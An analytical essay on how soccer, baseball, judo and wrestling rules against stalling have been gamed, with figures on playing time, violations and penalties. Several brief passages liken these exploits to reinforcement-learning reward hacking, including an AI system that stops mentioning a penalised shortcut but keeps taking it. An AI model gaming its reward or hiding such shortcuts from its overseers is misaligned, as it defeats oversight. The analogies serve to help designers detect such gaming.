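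Referees also misjudged how much time to add. Singleton and colleagues studied the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship, and found that referees added much more time to close second halves but sometimes cut short the first halves of close, low-scoring games, although the same rules apply to both halves. They attribute the difference to pressure from players, coaches and crowds, and think that tightening the rules won't solve the problem until referees have better support. Extra time at the end of a close match helps the side that is behind, so their findings don't mean that stalling always works.

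Even with perfect timekeeping, teams would have some reasons to delay. A pause lets tired players rest and interrupts an opponent who is playing well. It can also give a team time to prepare an attack, as happened with long throw-ins in 2025–26.

In 2024–25 the Premier League weakened its patch by telling referees to leave the first 30 seconds after each goal out of added time, though it described the new calculation as more accurate. Time in play fell by 72 seconds, to 56 minutes 58 seconds. With about three goals a match, the change would have removed about 90 seconds of added time, or about 50 seconds of actual play, so it could explain most of the fall.

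That season the league also told referees to be tougher on delays. According to the Premier League's *Effective Playing Time Delaying the Restart*, they were to show a yellow card for clear and deliberate actions that held up a restart. This penalty, which depended on the referee's judgment, doesn't seem to have had much effect. In 2025–26, teams took even longer over throw-ins, free kicks, goal kicks and corners, and Caley reports that the ball was in play for only 55 per cent of match time in the Premier League, the lowest share in years.

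Some of this may be displacement, where an exploit moves from the behaviour a patch covers to similar behaviour that it doesn't, but the evidence is weak. Delays did grow at the restarts that had no countdown, just after goalkeepers lost the chance to stand around with the ball. But the pace of play was already falling before the eight-second rule arrived, and Caley links the slow throw-ins to teams setting up scoring chances, which they would have wanted to do anyway.

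A more drastic option is to stop the clock whenever the ball goes out of play, as basketball does, so that no delay could shorten the game. Singleton and colleagues oppose this because they think matches would get even longer, with more interruptions and perhaps advertising breaks. Their prediction is plausible. A stopped clock would remove one reason to delay, but it would also remove the main reason for a side that needs a goal to hurry, so both teams could take as long as they liked over each restart. Soccer would then probably need countdowns as well.

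### The 2026 countdowns

In February 2026 the IFAB extended the countdown to other parts of the game, starting with that summer's World Cup. IFAB (2026) lists three main measures against time-wasting:

- If a referee thinks that a team is taking too long over a throw-in or goal kick, he starts a visible five-second count. A team that runs out of time on a throw-in loses it to the other side. On a goal kick, the other side gets a corner.
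- A player coming off for a substitute has ten seconds to leave the field after the board goes up. If he takes longer, he must still go, but his replacement can't come on until the first stoppage after a minute of play.
- A player who receives treatment on the field, or whose injury stops play, must go off and stay off for a minute after the restart.

The restart rule combines the referee's judgment with a fixed time limit. The count starts only once the referee decides that a player is dawdling, whereas basketball's shot clock starts automatically. This avoids hurrying a player who has to fetch the ball from behind an advertising board, but a lenient referee can leave the rule unenforced.

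The penalties are mild and roughly in proportion to the offence. They are also awkward for a team with a lead, which needs the ball and all eleven players to run down the clock and risks losing one or the other. They would do little about two teams that are both happy with the score, as West Germany and Austria were in Gijón in 1982.

*FIFA Chief Refereeing Officer Pierluigi Collina reflects on refereeing* (Collina, 2026) reports that in the 72 group-stage matches of the World Cup, teams lost four goal kicks and 11 throw-ins for exceeding the five-second limit, and one substituted player failed to leave the pitch within ten seconds. It calls the measures very effective. The substitution figure is more convincing evidence of this, because the ten-second count starts whether or not the referee suspects time-wasting. Collina also saw players run to the touchline when their team was winning and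 they had reason to delay. The low figures for throw-ins and goal kicks could mean that teams hurried or that referees seldom started the count.

League soccer offers better evidence, because Caley measured the delays themselves. Early in the 2026–27 season, matches in Europe's five biggest leagues had nearly five minutes less delay than in the previous season. Injury stoppages accounted for almost two minutes of the reduction, throw-ins for just over one, and goal kicks and substitutions together for about another minute. Teams took roughly three seconds less over each goal kick and two seconds less over each throw-in, which adds up because a match has dozens of throw-ins.

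The 2026 rules set no time limit for corner kicks, and teams spent as long on them as before. If players had sped up for some general reason, such as tougher refereeing or a change in tactical fashion, corners should have sped up too. The unchanged times also mean that teams hadn't moved their stalling to corners, at least by October. But coaches had had only two months to look for ways around the new limits, and delays may well increase later in the season, when more depends on each result.

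An RL designer who patches several exploits could use this method by tracking a similar behaviour that the patch does not target. If that behaviour changes as much as the patched one, something other than the patch is probably responsible. If it gets worse while the patched behaviour improves, displacement is the likely cause.

### Minutes in play and share of the match

Rulemakers measure how much soccer people get to see by the number of minutes the ball is in play and by that number as a share of the whole match. The same rule can improve one measure and worsen the other.

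Suppose a match lasts 100 minutes, with the ball in play for 56. If the referee adds another five minutes and play continues at the same pace, the ball is in play for almost 59 minutes, but the share of time in play is still 56 per cent. If the players instead cut five minutes of delay and the referee adds five minutes less at the end, the match lasts 95 minutes, still with 56 in play, and the share rises to 59 per cent.

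The first case resembles what happened after referees began adding time more strictly in 2022 and 2023, when minutes in play rose even though teams stalled as much as ever. The second case is closer to the effect of the 2026 countdowns, although Caley finds that both measures rose in league matches while the average match got slightly shorter.

Comparing the 2022 and 2026 World Cups is harder because FIFA introduced a compulsory drinks break in the middle of each half. Northeastern University's *8 numbers that tell the World Cup’s story over the first week* (2026) counts 48 of these breaks in the first 24 matches, lasting a total of 157.7 minutes, or about six and a half minutes a match. If a match would otherwise have had 58 minutes of play in 100, these breaks cut the share of time in play to about 54 per cent, even if the referee adds back every second and no player wastes any time.

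A simple before-and-after comparison of time in play would mix the effect of the countdowns with that of other changes. Goals rose from 2.56 a match in the first round of 2022 to 3.12, which means more celebrations and restarts. Fouls fell from 27.7 a match to 24.4, which means fewer free kicks. Brennan Klein, a data researcher at Northeastern, thinks the expansion from 32 to 48 teams may explain the extra goals, and that referees let more minor contact go.

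The right measure depends on what the rule is for. A leading team stalls to reduce the amount of soccer left, so minutes in play show whether stalling has succeeded. The share of the match in play shows how much of it spectators spend waiting. The time teams take over each throw-in, goal kick or substitution is better than either for judging a particular patch, because that is what the patch tries to change. But it can't show whether teams have started stalling in other ways, so rulemakers also need one of the broader measures.

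### Players who are really hurt

The injury rule saved the most time of the three, and it also carries the most risk. Injury stoppages in the big five leagues fell from 2.6 a match to 1.3, and it is unlikely that actual injuries fell that much.

The Premier League's 2024–25 guidance, *Effective Playing Time Managing Momentum*, already required most injured players to leave the pitch for treatment and stay off for a time after the restart. According to Tottenham Hotspur's *New rules for the 2026/27 Premier League season*, the new rule raised the league's wait from 30 seconds to a minute. It exempts goalkeepers and players injured by fouls that earn the opponent a yellow or red card. Without the second exemption, a team could gain a minute against ten players by injuring an opponent.

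Caley finds that teams playing with ten while a teammate waits to return concede chances at a rate that would lose them a full match by two goals. Some of this may reflect where injuries happen, since a team already defending near its own goal when a player goes down will often face more pressure after the restart anyway.

Over a single minute, however, two goals a match comes to 2 ÷ 90, or about 0.02 goals. A team would have to lose a player this way about 45 times before the expected loss added up to one goal. That is still enough to deter players who go down only to waste time, because the gain from faking is also small when referees are supposed to add back the time lost to injuries. The loss is also small enough that a player with a real injury does his team little harm by getting treatment.

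The rule applies to real and faked injuries alike, so it discourages players from seeking treatment for either. A player with a sore ankle may try to run it off, and one who feels dazed after a clash of heads has a reason to wave the doctor away. The Premier League's 2025–26 guidance reduced this danger by having the referee call for medical staff as soon as he stopped play for a suspected head injury, without waiting for the player to ask. But the player still had to leave the field for at least 30 seconds, so he had something to gain by getting up before the referee noticed.

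Collina wrote that the number of injuries at the World Cup had "dramatically decreased", and that players had rarely needed medical staff to come on. But requests for treatment are only a proxy for injuries, and they fall both when players stop faking and when they hide that they are hurt. Pablo Zabaleta, a former Argentina defender in the FIFA group that studied the tournament, attributed the drop to less faking. FIFA (2026) quotes him as saying that players were "not going down and wasting time" because they knew they would have to leave their team with ten.

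He is probably right about most of them. Caley reports that the average injury stoppage has become somewhat longer, which makes sense if the brief, unnecessary ones have disappeared. But the average would also rise if some players were hiding moderate injuries, because a higher proportion of the remaining stoppages would be for serious ones. A better test would be to compare the injuries that club doctors diagnose after matches with the number treated on the field. If more players now finish a match with an injury that nobody looked at, the rule is doing more harm than the stoppage figures suggest.

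### Goalkeepers who sit down

Goalkeepers are exempt because a team can hardly play for a minute without one. But the exemption meant that a goalkeeper could sit down and signal for the physio, wait while his teammates went to the touchline for instructions from their coach, then get up and carry on. The league describes this routine in *Premier League to adopt 'goalkeeper tactical timeout' rule in 2026-27* (Shaw, 2026). It can waste time, break an opponent's momentum or serve as an unofficial timeout. American football has had a similar problem with feigned injuries.

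The IFAB agreed in February 2026 to look for a deterrent, and in April it approved a trial. IFAB's *Goalkeeper injury* requires an outfield player to leave the field until a minute after the restart if the goalkeeper receives treatment or his injury stops play. If the goalkeeper needs more treatment during that minute, the minute starts again.

The trial has two versions. In one, the team captain has to leave. In the other, the coach has ten seconds to choose a player, and the captain has to leave if the coach doesn't choose. Men's and women's professional soccer in England adopted the second version for 2026–27. It is milder because the coach can pick the player the team will miss least. The captain may be the team's best defender, so automatically removing the captain would be a stronger deterrent but also a more arbitrary one.

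Nobody has to leave if the goalkeeper is bleeding, has a severe injury such as a serious head injury or a heart problem, or needs immediate treatment after a foul for which the referee gives a free kick. The same applies if he collides with an outfield player and both need attention, or if he says he doesn't need treatment and the referee hasn't already stopped play for him. Without that last condition, he could go down, get play stopped and then say he felt fine.

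These exceptions make the trial safer than a flat rule would be, but a team could abuse some of them. The IFAB's wording covers a collision with any outfield player, apparently including a teammate. A goalkeeper and a defender who bump into each other and both stay down could therefore still give their coach a timeout without penalty. Referees would have to decide whether the players were really hurt, which is the judgment the rule is meant to make unnecessary.

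A goalkeeper may also play on with an injury to spare his team a minute with ten players. He may be less likely to than an outfield player, because he doesn't have to leave the field himself, but his teammates and coach still have a reason to want him back on his feet.

No results from the trial appear to be public as of early December 2026. The IFAB requires participating competitions to supply technical data and feedback. A fall in goalkeeper stoppages would be easy to measure but would raise the same question as the fall in outfield injuries. The most useful data would include doctors' post-match findings.

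## Baseball's pitch clock

Baseball has no game clock. A game normally lasts nine innings, and in each inning each team bats until it has made three outs, so a team can't protect a lead by letting time run out. Baseball-Reference's *Pace of play* notes that teams sometimes stalled when they expected rain or a curfew to end a game, but this was rare. Delay usually helped in smaller ways. A pitcher who waits before throwing gets some rest and can upset the batter's timing, and a batter who steps away can do the same to the pitcher.

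Thousands of small delays made games long. Major League Baseball (MLB), the top North American league, dealt with them in 2023 by putting a clock on each pitch.

### Limits that umpires ignored

The rulebook had long set a time limit for each pitch when nobody was on base, 20 seconds at first and 12 from 2007. If a pitcher took longer, the umpire was supposed to call a ball. A batter walks to first base after four balls and is out after three strikes.

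Umpires hardly ever enforced this limit, much as soccer referees ignored the six-second limit on goalkeepers. A likely reason is that the umpire had to keep the time himself, with no clock that players and spectators could see. The severity of the penalty can't be the explanation here, because a single ball is a mild penalty.

Other attempts went no better. According to Baseball-Reference, umpires largely ignored a rule against batters stepping out between pitches, and rules about getting ready between innings carried no penalties. In 2015 a league campaign shortened the average game by about six minutes, but Polora's *How much shorter are baseball games since the pitch clock?* (2026) reports that almost all of that gain had disappeared by May 2016.

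The average game grew from 2 hours 33 minutes in 1981 to 3 hours 10 minutes in 2021. Players took more time between pitches, and games also had more pitches, because strikeouts nearly doubled over those years and a strikeout takes more pitches than other outs. David Smith, who founded the baseball archive Retrosheet, concluded that the number of pitches was the biggest factor. The league had no practical way to order fewer strikeouts, but it could limit the time between pitches.

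Major League Baseball first tried the pitch clock in the minor leagues, where it cut the average game by 25 minutes in 2022. The major leagues adopted the clock the next year, over the players' union's objections. Their average game became 24 minutes shorter, nearly the same reduction as in the minors.

### The clock and the ways to stop it

The 2023 rules gave the pitcher 15 seconds to start his delivery with the bases empty and 20 with a runner on base. MLB cut the 20 seconds to 18 in 2024. If the pitcher is late, the umpire calls an automatic ball. The batter must be in the batter's box and "alert to the pitcher" with at least eight seconds left, or he gets an automatic strike. Like basketball's shot clock, the timer runs whether or not an official suspects anyone of stalling.

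With a clock alone, players could still have stalled. A pitcher with a runner on base could have reset the clock by stepping off the rubber, the slab he throws from, or by throwing to a base to keep the runner close. A batter could have called time whenever he liked. MLB therefore limited both. The pitcher may step off or throw to a base a total of two times during a batter's turn. If he does so a third time without getting the runner out, the umpire calls a balk, which moves every runner up a base. The batter gets one timeout per turn. He may also step out of the batter's box with more than eight seconds left if the pitcher isn't on the rubber, but the clock keeps running.

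The league had to make many exceptions. *MLB sends clarifications on new rules to clubs* (2023) describes the fifth explanatory memo of that spring. The timer operator had to hold the clock after a pitch knocked the batter down, or while a pitcher who had run to cover first base walked back. Umpires could allow extra time if PitchCom, an electronic device for choosing pitches, broke down, but only if they believed the player wasn't trying to get around the clock. A player who forgot to bring the device onto the field would get no extra time. The league also planned to monitor how quickly the bat boys and girls worked.

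### Making an opponent break the rule

The first notable exploits didn't waste time at all. Players used the new rules to trap or rush each other.

In a spring training game in 2023, Max Scherzer of the New York Mets held the ball until the Washington batter, Riley Adams, used his only timeout. Scherzer stayed in his throwing position and pitched the instant Adams was ready again, and Adams swung and missed for strike three. A clip circulated on 3 March. *MLB closing big loophole with pitch clock?* (Albert, 2023) reports that by the next day MLB had sent teams a memo telling umpires to penalise any pitcher who threw before the batter was "reasonably set". The penalty was a ball, or a balk with runners on base.

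Quick pitches were already banned to protect batters from being hit, so the league only had to explain in a memo how the ban applied under the clock. The memo covered the sudden throw but not the long hold before it, so pitchers could still wait out most of the clock to make a batter uncomfortable, and many later did.

Batters also found a trick, which relied on the rule that a pitcher may not start his delivery until the batter is in the box and alert. On 13 May 2023, Willson Contreras of St. Louis looked ready to hit but kept one foot outside the box, and the Boston pitcher Kenley Jansen began to throw. The umpire called a violation on Jansen. He called another later in the same at-bat, when Contreras already had three balls, which put Contreras on first base.

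MLB acted four days later. Associated Press' *MLB warns teams that batters may not try to trick pitchers* (2023) reports that the league told umpires to treat batters who pretended to be ready as circumventing the rules, with a warning for the first offence and a strike for the next. Teams with several repeat offenders would face discipline. Contreras admitted that he had been pretending and suggested calling the new restriction "the Willson rule". The instruction was the league's eighth clarification since the start of spring training.

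Both exploits depended on having an opponent, which helps explain why MLB fixed them so fast, since the player who lost out had reason to complain. When an RL system games its reward while working alone, there is usually no injured party to report it. If a designer trains two systems against each other, one might learn to provoke penalties against the other, which would be closer to the Contreras trick.

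A third case took over three years to settle. At the plate, José Caballero looks down until the clock has almost reached eight seconds. The pitcher has to wait, and commits a violation if he pitches early. Berrouard (2026), in *Jose Caballero needs to stop his antics at the plate*, traces the resulting quarrels back to May 2023, when Caballero was with Seattle and a confrontation with Houston's catcher emptied both benches.

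MLB didn't ban the routine until 22 July 2026, two days after the benches emptied again, this time in a game between Pittsburgh and Caballero's new team, the New York Yankees. According to KTBB's *Yankees’ José Caballero targeted by MLB for crackdown on plate routine* (2026), the league told umpires to penalise him without a warning, but nobody told the Yankees before the game. Their manager, Aaron Boone, had relied on earlier conversations with the league when he told Caballero to look up at nine seconds so that he would be alert by eight.

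The league relied on its rule against batters deceiving pitchers. Caballero objected that he couldn't be tricking anyone because he did the same thing every time. He had a point, since a pitcher who knew the routine also knew to wait. The umpire, Quinn Wolcott, said that Caballero was trying to make pitchers commit a violation and that no other batter spent so long looking down. Wolcott may well be right, but the behavior he described is closer to baiting or stalling than to deception.

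Moving the deadline from eight seconds to ten would have been clearer, but it would have changed the rule for every batter in mid-season because of one player. The broad wording let MLB act without changing the deadline, as soccer's ban on deliberate tricks had let referees punish kneeling headers, but a batter can now meet the stated deadline and still get a strike. Enforcement was also slow. The argument over Caballero's penalty held up play for two and a half minutes, and one over a warning in June had taken more than two, far longer than the routine itself.

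### Shorter games and fewer violations

The average length of a nine-inning game fell from 3:04 in 2022 to 2:40 in 2023 and 2:36 in 2024, then rose to 2:38 in 2025, according to Associated Press' *Average time of 9-inning game up 2 minutes to 2:38* (2025). A game has roughly 290 pitches, so the first year's reduction was about five seconds a pitch. The number of nine-inning games lasting three and a half hours or more fell from 391 in 2021 to three in 2025.

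Polora finds that every team's average game got shorter in 2023, by between 18 and 30 minutes, and that the slowest team that year was quicker than the fastest team of 2022. MLB also introduced larger bases and limits on where fielders could stand that season, so the clock may not explain the whole drop, but neither change gave players an obvious reason to work faster. The drop should be measured from 2022, because games had already become about six minutes shorter that year. According to Associated Press' *MLB average game time drops 6 minutes ahead of pitch clock*, PitchCom probably helped, because pitchers stepped off less often to go over the catcher's hand signals.

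The clock shortened games without reducing strikeouts, which Smith considered the main reason games had grown longer. There were roughly 16.5 strikeouts a game in 2025, about as many as before.

Players soon learned to avoid penalties. Violations fell from 2.03 a game in the first week of spring training in 2023 to 1.03 in the week before the memo of 22 March. They averaged 0.70 a game in the opening weeks of the regular season and 0.32 a year later, according to Associated Press' *Average game time drops 1 minute to 2:36 in second season* (2024). Meridiano's *Sigue bajando* (2026) gives full-season totals of 1,048 in 2023, 602 in 2024, 465 in 2025 and 387 in 2026. The 2026 total is about one violation every six games. Pitchers committed 290 of them and batters 92. Caballero had the most of any batter, with four.

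These figures show that players had learned the rule, but not that they were playing faster. Violations fell by more than a third between 2024 and 2026, while games got longer. Players had become better at judging how much of the clock they could safely use. An RL designer who tracked only how often a system broke a limit could miss a similar change.

### Drift towards the limit

In 2023, the pitch clock's first season, the average game time rose from 2:37 in April to 2:44 in September, according to Associated Press' *MLB average game time drops to 2:36, the lowest since 1984* (2024). MLB then took two seconds off the clock with runners on base, and in 2024 the monthly averages stayed between 2:34 and 2:37.

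If about two pitches in five come with a runner on base, cutting two seconds from each of those would save nearly four minutes a game. The season average fell by about that much, but the clock change would save that much only if every pitcher had been using the full 20 seconds. The league also shortened the time allowed for pitching changes in 2024, so the tighter clock probably explains only part of the drop.

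The Miami Herald's *MLB games are taking longer again* (2026) reports that the first 421 games of 2026 averaged 2:43, six minutes more than at the same point in 2025. Pitchers hurried in 2023 because they feared violations, but each year since then they have let the clock run lower before throwing. Many now run it down deliberately to "freeze" the batter, even with nobody on base.

Batters have also called more timeouts, from 7.7 a game early in the 2023 season to 12.8 in 2024, 14.4 in 2025 and 16.9 in 2026. The two trends probably reinforce each other, because a batter who has waited ten seconds has a good reason to call time, as Adams did against Scherzer.

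Several other things lengthened games in 2026, and their rough sizes can be worked out from the Miami Herald's figures:

- A new system let players challenge the umpire's ball and strike calls. At 4.1 challenges a game, it added 63 seconds.
- Teams threw five more pitches a game between them. At about 20 seconds each, that is another 100 seconds.
- The Miami and Colorado coaches began choosing pitches from the dugout, which added a second or more to each of their teams' pitches. Spread over the whole league, this comes to about 25 seconds a game.
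- Batters took two and a half more timeouts a game than in 2025. If each cost 15 seconds, they added nearly 40 seconds.

Together these account for nearly four of the six minutes. The remaining two minutes or so amount to less than half a second per pitch, and some of that is presumably pitchers waiting longer. Front Office Sports (2026) reports that MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, was comfortable with slightly longer games in return for more accurate calls, but on these figures the challenges explain only about a sixth of the increase.

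The drift is small so far. Games in April 2026 were still 21 minutes shorter than the 2022 average, whereas the six minutes saved in 2015 were lost in about a year. A pitcher can use all the time on the clock but is penalized for exceeding it, so this part of the drift will eventually stop.

Timeouts leave more room for stalling. About 75 batters come up in a typical game, and each may call time once, so batters are using less than a quarter of their allowance. If they used all of it, at 15 seconds a time, games would last over 14 minutes longer. That would undo more than half of what the clock saved without anyone breaking a rule. The allowance made sense in 2023, when few batters used it, but MLB may have to reduce it if use keeps rising.

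### More stolen bases

Limiting how often pitchers could step off also changed how runners behaved. A runner steals a base by running to it while the pitcher throws to the batter, and the pitcher's main defence is to throw to the runner's current base first. After two such throws, a third is risky, so the runner can start further from that base.

Steals rose about 41 per cent, from 2,486 in 2022 to 3,503 in 2023. The larger bases also helped by shortening the distance from first to second by four and a half inches. The clock may have helped too, because a runner can see when the pitcher is about to run out of time and will have to throw.

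MLB was happy with this result because it wanted more action as well as shorter games. But the result came from a rule meant to stop pitchers from resetting the clock, and that rule could just as easily have changed the balance between pitchers and runners in a way the league disliked.

### The dispute over pitchers' injuries

The most serious objection to the clock is that it may hurt pitchers, who now have less time to recover between throws. The union objected again when MLB shortened the clock for 2024. That spring its head, Tony Clark, said the timer might have contributed to injuries and called the league's unwillingness to study the effects "an unprecedented threat to our game". The league replied that Clark was ignoring the fact that pitchers had been throwing harder and with more spin for decades, and that both are correlated with arm injuries.

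The league's answer is a good reason not to blame the clock for every injury since 2023, because injuries were rising long before it. But the clock could still be making things somewhat worse, since pitchers could be throwing harder than ever and also resting too little.

MLB also cited a Johns Hopkins University analysis that, by the league's account, found no higher risk of injury among pitchers who worked quickly in 2023 or among those who had sped up. The second finding is more useful because the clock forced slow workers to change their habits and barely affected those who were already quick. If lost rest was causing injuries, the slow workers should have suffered most. However, a single season is not much data, and a modest increase in risk would be easy to miss.

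## Passivity penalties in judo and wrestling

Basketball's shot clock and baseball's pitch clock work because everyone can see whose turn it is to act. In judo and wrestling, both athletes may attack at any moment and neither has to. If a minute passes without a serious attempt to throw, one, both, or neither of them may be stalling. Combat sports have therefore relied mainly on penalties, with a referee deciding who is avoiding the fight.

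### Why waiting can be good judo

A senior judo contest lasts four minutes. A throw that lands the opponent cleanly on their back scores ippon and ends the contest. A less complete throw scores waza-ari or the smaller yuko, and two waza-ari make an ippon. If the scores are level after four minutes, the athletes go into golden score, an extra period with no time limit in which the first score wins.

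Attacking in judo is risky because an athlete usually has to step in or turn to throw, and an opponent who is ready can counter and win the contest. Waiting until the opponent is off balance is therefore part of the skill. A fixed time limit like basketball's shot clock would force athletes to attack at bad moments, against opponents who knew roughly when to expect it.

One athlete can also cause the other's inactivity. A judoka can trap the opponent's sleeve to keep the opponent from attacking, without attacking either. A clock that recorded 30 seconds of inactivity couldn't show which athlete was responsible.

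The usual penalty in judo is a shido, a warning for a minor offence. The International Judo Federation (IJF) lets referees award it according to an athlete's "intention" or the situation. Many offences earn one, including failing to attack, adopting an excessively defensive posture, avoiding the opponent's grip and deliberately leaving the contest area. A third shido disqualifies the athlete from the contest. In 2025 a judoka with a normal grip had 30 seconds to attack, but only "if there is a positive progression", so even the time limit depended on the referee's judgement.

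### What a shido costs

The IJF has repeatedly changed the value of a shido. *New IJF Refereeing Rules 2008* (Kawaguchi, 2008) describes a scale in which the first shido was a warning that gave the opponent no score, the second gave the opponent a yuko, the third a waza-ari and the fourth an ippon, so an athlete could build a lead from the opponent's penalties without throwing anybody.

By 2013 shidos no longer turned into points, but they still broke ties. According to Judo Canada (2020), that year's rules were announced on 2 December 2012 and trialled from the Paris Grand Slam to the world championships in Rio. The European Judo Union, or EJU (2012), reported that the first score or penalty decided the match in golden score, so a single shido could be worth as much as a throw. A judoka whose opponent had just received a shido was ahead in an otherwise level contest and had a new reason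 to stall.

Under the IJF's *Adaptation of the judo refereeing rules* (2017), contests with level scores went to golden score (overtime), regardless of how many shidos (penalties) each judoka had. In golden score, a judoka still lost if they received a shido that left them with more than their opponent. The IJF removed that last tie-breaker for 2018. The IJF's *Explanatory guide of the judo refereeing rules* (2017) states the principle as "A penalty is never a score", with disqualification as the only exception.

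| Rules from | Shido that disqualifies | Effect of earlier shidos |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Fourth | Second and third give the opponent points |
| 2013 | Fourth | Break ties, including in golden score |
| 2017 | Third | Break ties in golden score only |
| 2018 | Third | None on the score |

The IJF kept the 2018 principle in 2025. It brought back yuko, a score it had dropped in 2017, and *IJF's Judo presents the new rules (2024)* states that the whole package is meant to put "the decision of each contest in the hands of the athletes". Having more kinds of score should leave fewer tied contests for penalties to decide.

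According to JudoInside, the IJF cut the time allowed for an attack from up to 45 seconds to 30 for 2025. The limit is 45 again in Federația Română de Judo's *Regulament de arbitraj* (2026), a translation of the IJF's January 2026 rules. Attacks on the ground now count as activity, as do attempts to throw. According to the IJF's *Rules confirmed ahead of a new season* (2026), the rules were to stay fixed from that year's Ulaanbaatar Grand Slam until the 2028 Olympics, so anyone who finds a loophole may be able to use it for two years.

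### False attacks

An athlete can easily avoid a penalty for not attacking by faking attacks. A judoka can drop to their knees under the opponent as if starting a throw, then wait for the referee to stop the action and stand both athletes up. This breaks the opponent's grip, gives the faker a rest and makes them look active. If any attack restarted a 45-second count, five attacks would be enough to avoid a penalty throughout a four-minute contest, while a 30-second count would require seven. Shortening the limit therefore gives athletes a reason to make more fake attacks as well as more real ones.

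The IJF gives false attacks their own place among the shido offences. IJF lists these signs:

- The attacker has no intention of throwing.
- The attacker has no grip, or lets go of it immediately.
- One or more fake attacks fail to break the opponent's balance.
- The attacker puts a leg between the opponent's legs to block an attack.
- The attacker has no realistic possibility of throwing.

A referee can see whether a judoka has a grip but has to guess what they intend. In the IJF's *New rules what to remember*, published before the 2025 season, head referee director Florin Daniel Lascau said that referees would take realistic chances of throwing into account. These are easier to judge than intention, but an outclassed judoka may try as hard as possible and still have no realistic chance. They could then receive a shido either for attacking badly or for not attacking at all.

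The rules themselves probably caused some poor attacks. For a long time, judoka who took an unorthodox grip were expected to "attack immediately", a requirement that van Essen (2024) called ridiculous because it left no time to set anything up. They had to let go, risk a shido or try an attack that was unlikely to work. The 2025 rules allowed more time, though less than for a conventional grip.

Penalising fake attacks as well as inactivity helps only if referees can recognise the fakes. If they can't, athletes learn to fake more convincingly, much as an AI system penalised for mentioning a shortcut may stop mentioning it but keep taking it.

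### Playing for the third shido

Athletes can also use the penalty against each other. *Comparison of Individual Penalties According to Gender and Weight Categories*, a study of four world championships, describes drawing penalties on an opponent as an essential and very effective tactical skill. A judoka might take a strong grip early, walk the opponent back towards the edge and look like the only one who wants to fight.

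Suppose that in golden score one judoka has two shidos and the other has none. Suppose also that a serious attack by the unpenalised judoka has a 10 per cent chance of scoring and an 8 per cent chance of being countered for a score. If they only press forward and look busy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the referee penalises their opponent and an 8 per cent chance that the referee penalises them. Both choices give the same chance of winning immediately, but a successful counter would lose them the contest, while a first shido would have no immediate effect. Penalties no longer count as points, but the incentive to look busy rather than attack remains because a third shido still loses the contest.

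Armen Bagdasarov, the IJF's head referee director, acknowledged in EJU's *More Techniques and Less Tactics* (2026) that judo had seen "a lot of tactical fights" and said he wanted athletes to train "in the dojo, not in the gym". The 2026 adjustments narrowed some offences. According to British Judo's *2026 Contest Rules to be Implemented from 21 February* (2026), athletes could now break a grip with one hand and let go without penalty, but doing so with two hands still earned a shido.

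In *Reporting from the Paris Grand Slam*, Knoester (2026) thought that changes to the rules on grips and stepping out had greatly reduced attempts to force penalties. She refereed 31 contests at the event and reported that officials penalised false attacks quickly and gave third shidos even to athletes who were winning late in a contest. This is one referee's impression of one event, but it suggests that officials were willing to use a severe penalty, unlike soccer referees with the six-second rule. They were probably more willing because athletes first get two warnings that carry no immediate consequence.

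In one contest at Paris, the referee repeatedly urged both athletes to fight, then disqualified them after nine minutes of golden score. As in the 1937 women's table tennis final, the threat of disqualifying both athletes gives one who expects to lose little reason to stop stalling.

### Before and after the reforms

The 2013 rules did not produce the intended increase in attacking, at least at first. *Judo rules*, by Calmet, Pierantozzi and colleagues, reviews a study by Franchini and colleagues of the European championships before and after the change. Penalties rose and smaller scores fell for both sexes, while ippons rose only for men. By the 2016 Olympics, penalties had fallen below their 2012 level, but ippons and waza-ari had not increased. Athletes may have learned to avoid penalties without attacking better, as baseball players learned to avoid clock violations while taking more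 time.

For the 2017 reform, Calmet and colleagues compared 765 matches at the 2015 world championships with 768 at the 2017 championships:

| Share of matches | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden score, women | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| Golden score, men | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Disqualification on shidos, women | 2.2% | 11.0% |
| Disqualification on shidos, men | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| No penalty at all | 20.4% | 23.3% |

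Averaged across weight classes, penalties fell from about 1.2 per athlete per match to 0.9 among men, and from 0.9 to 0.8 among women. Referees were also allowing more inactivity before they gave a shido, so fewer penalties may not mean less stalling. The number of ippons didn't change. Waza-ari rose from roughly 0.3 per athlete per match to 0.4, even with the yukos of 2015 counted as waza-ari. Some of this increase may reflect a real change in how athletes fought, but the IJF had also made ippon harder to earn, and for that year two waza-ari no longer ended a contest, so athletes had more opportunity to collect them.

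The jump in contests going to golden score is more informative. The IJF had cut men's contests from five minutes to four, which would leave more of them level at full time, but women's contests were already four minutes long, and the share of them going to golden score nearly tripled. The most likely explanation is that shidos had been deciding many contests that were level on scores when time ran out. Judging by the women's figures, shidos decided perhaps one contest in seven this way, or somewhat fewer because merging yuko with waza-ari also made ties more common.

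Among women, disqualifications on shidos rose by nearly nine percentage points, more than half the increase in golden scores. Part of the rise in disqualifications was automatic, since the limit had dropped from four shidos to three. But the reform also seems to have replaced many narrow wins on penalties with disqualifications, which would have been little improvement for spectators who disliked seeing referees decide contests.

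The increase in golden-score contests lasted. *Combat Time in International Male Judo Competitions*, a meta-analysis, reports that 3 per cent of men's contests went to golden score in 2013 and 21 per cent in 2018–19. The share that ended before full time hardly changed over the same period, going from 63.2 to 64.7 per cent. Since full time now came a minute sooner, men were finishing contests somewhat faster.

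*The effects of weight categories on the time-motion analysis* finds that women's contests decided in regular time became shorter after 2017, and suggests that athletes hurried to avoid golden score. They may have, but the reform also took level contests, which had run the full four minutes, out of the regular-time group. That would shorten the average even if everybody fought as before.

### Wrestling's ball draw

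Wrestling's federation, then called FILA, tried a stranger remedy for inactivity. From 2005, a match was the best of three two-minute periods. In freestyle, which allows attacks on the legs, if a period ended 0–0, the referee drew a coloured ball to choose one wrestler. That wrestler started an extra spell of up to 30 seconds already holding his opponent's leg. If he scored, he won the period; otherwise his opponent did.

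This leg clinch guaranteed a winner and usually favoured the wrestler who held the leg, but a draw decided who that would be. If the two wrestlers were about equally good in the clinch, each had about an even chance of winning before the draw, however large the holder's advantage. For example, if the holder won 80 per cent of the time, each wrestler had a 50 per cent chance of being the 80 per cent favourite and a 50 per cent chance of being the 20 per cent underdog, which gave him a 50 per cent chance overall.

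An underdog with a 30 per cent chance of winning a period in open wrestling could therefore raise it to 50 per cent by keeping the period scoreless. Doing so every period raised his chance of winning the match from 22 per cent to 50. Two evenly matched wrestlers had less to gain, but neither lost anything by waiting, and both saved energy. Wrestling had written into its rules the kind of coin toss that Haguenauer and Marin had used to get around a time limit in table tennis.

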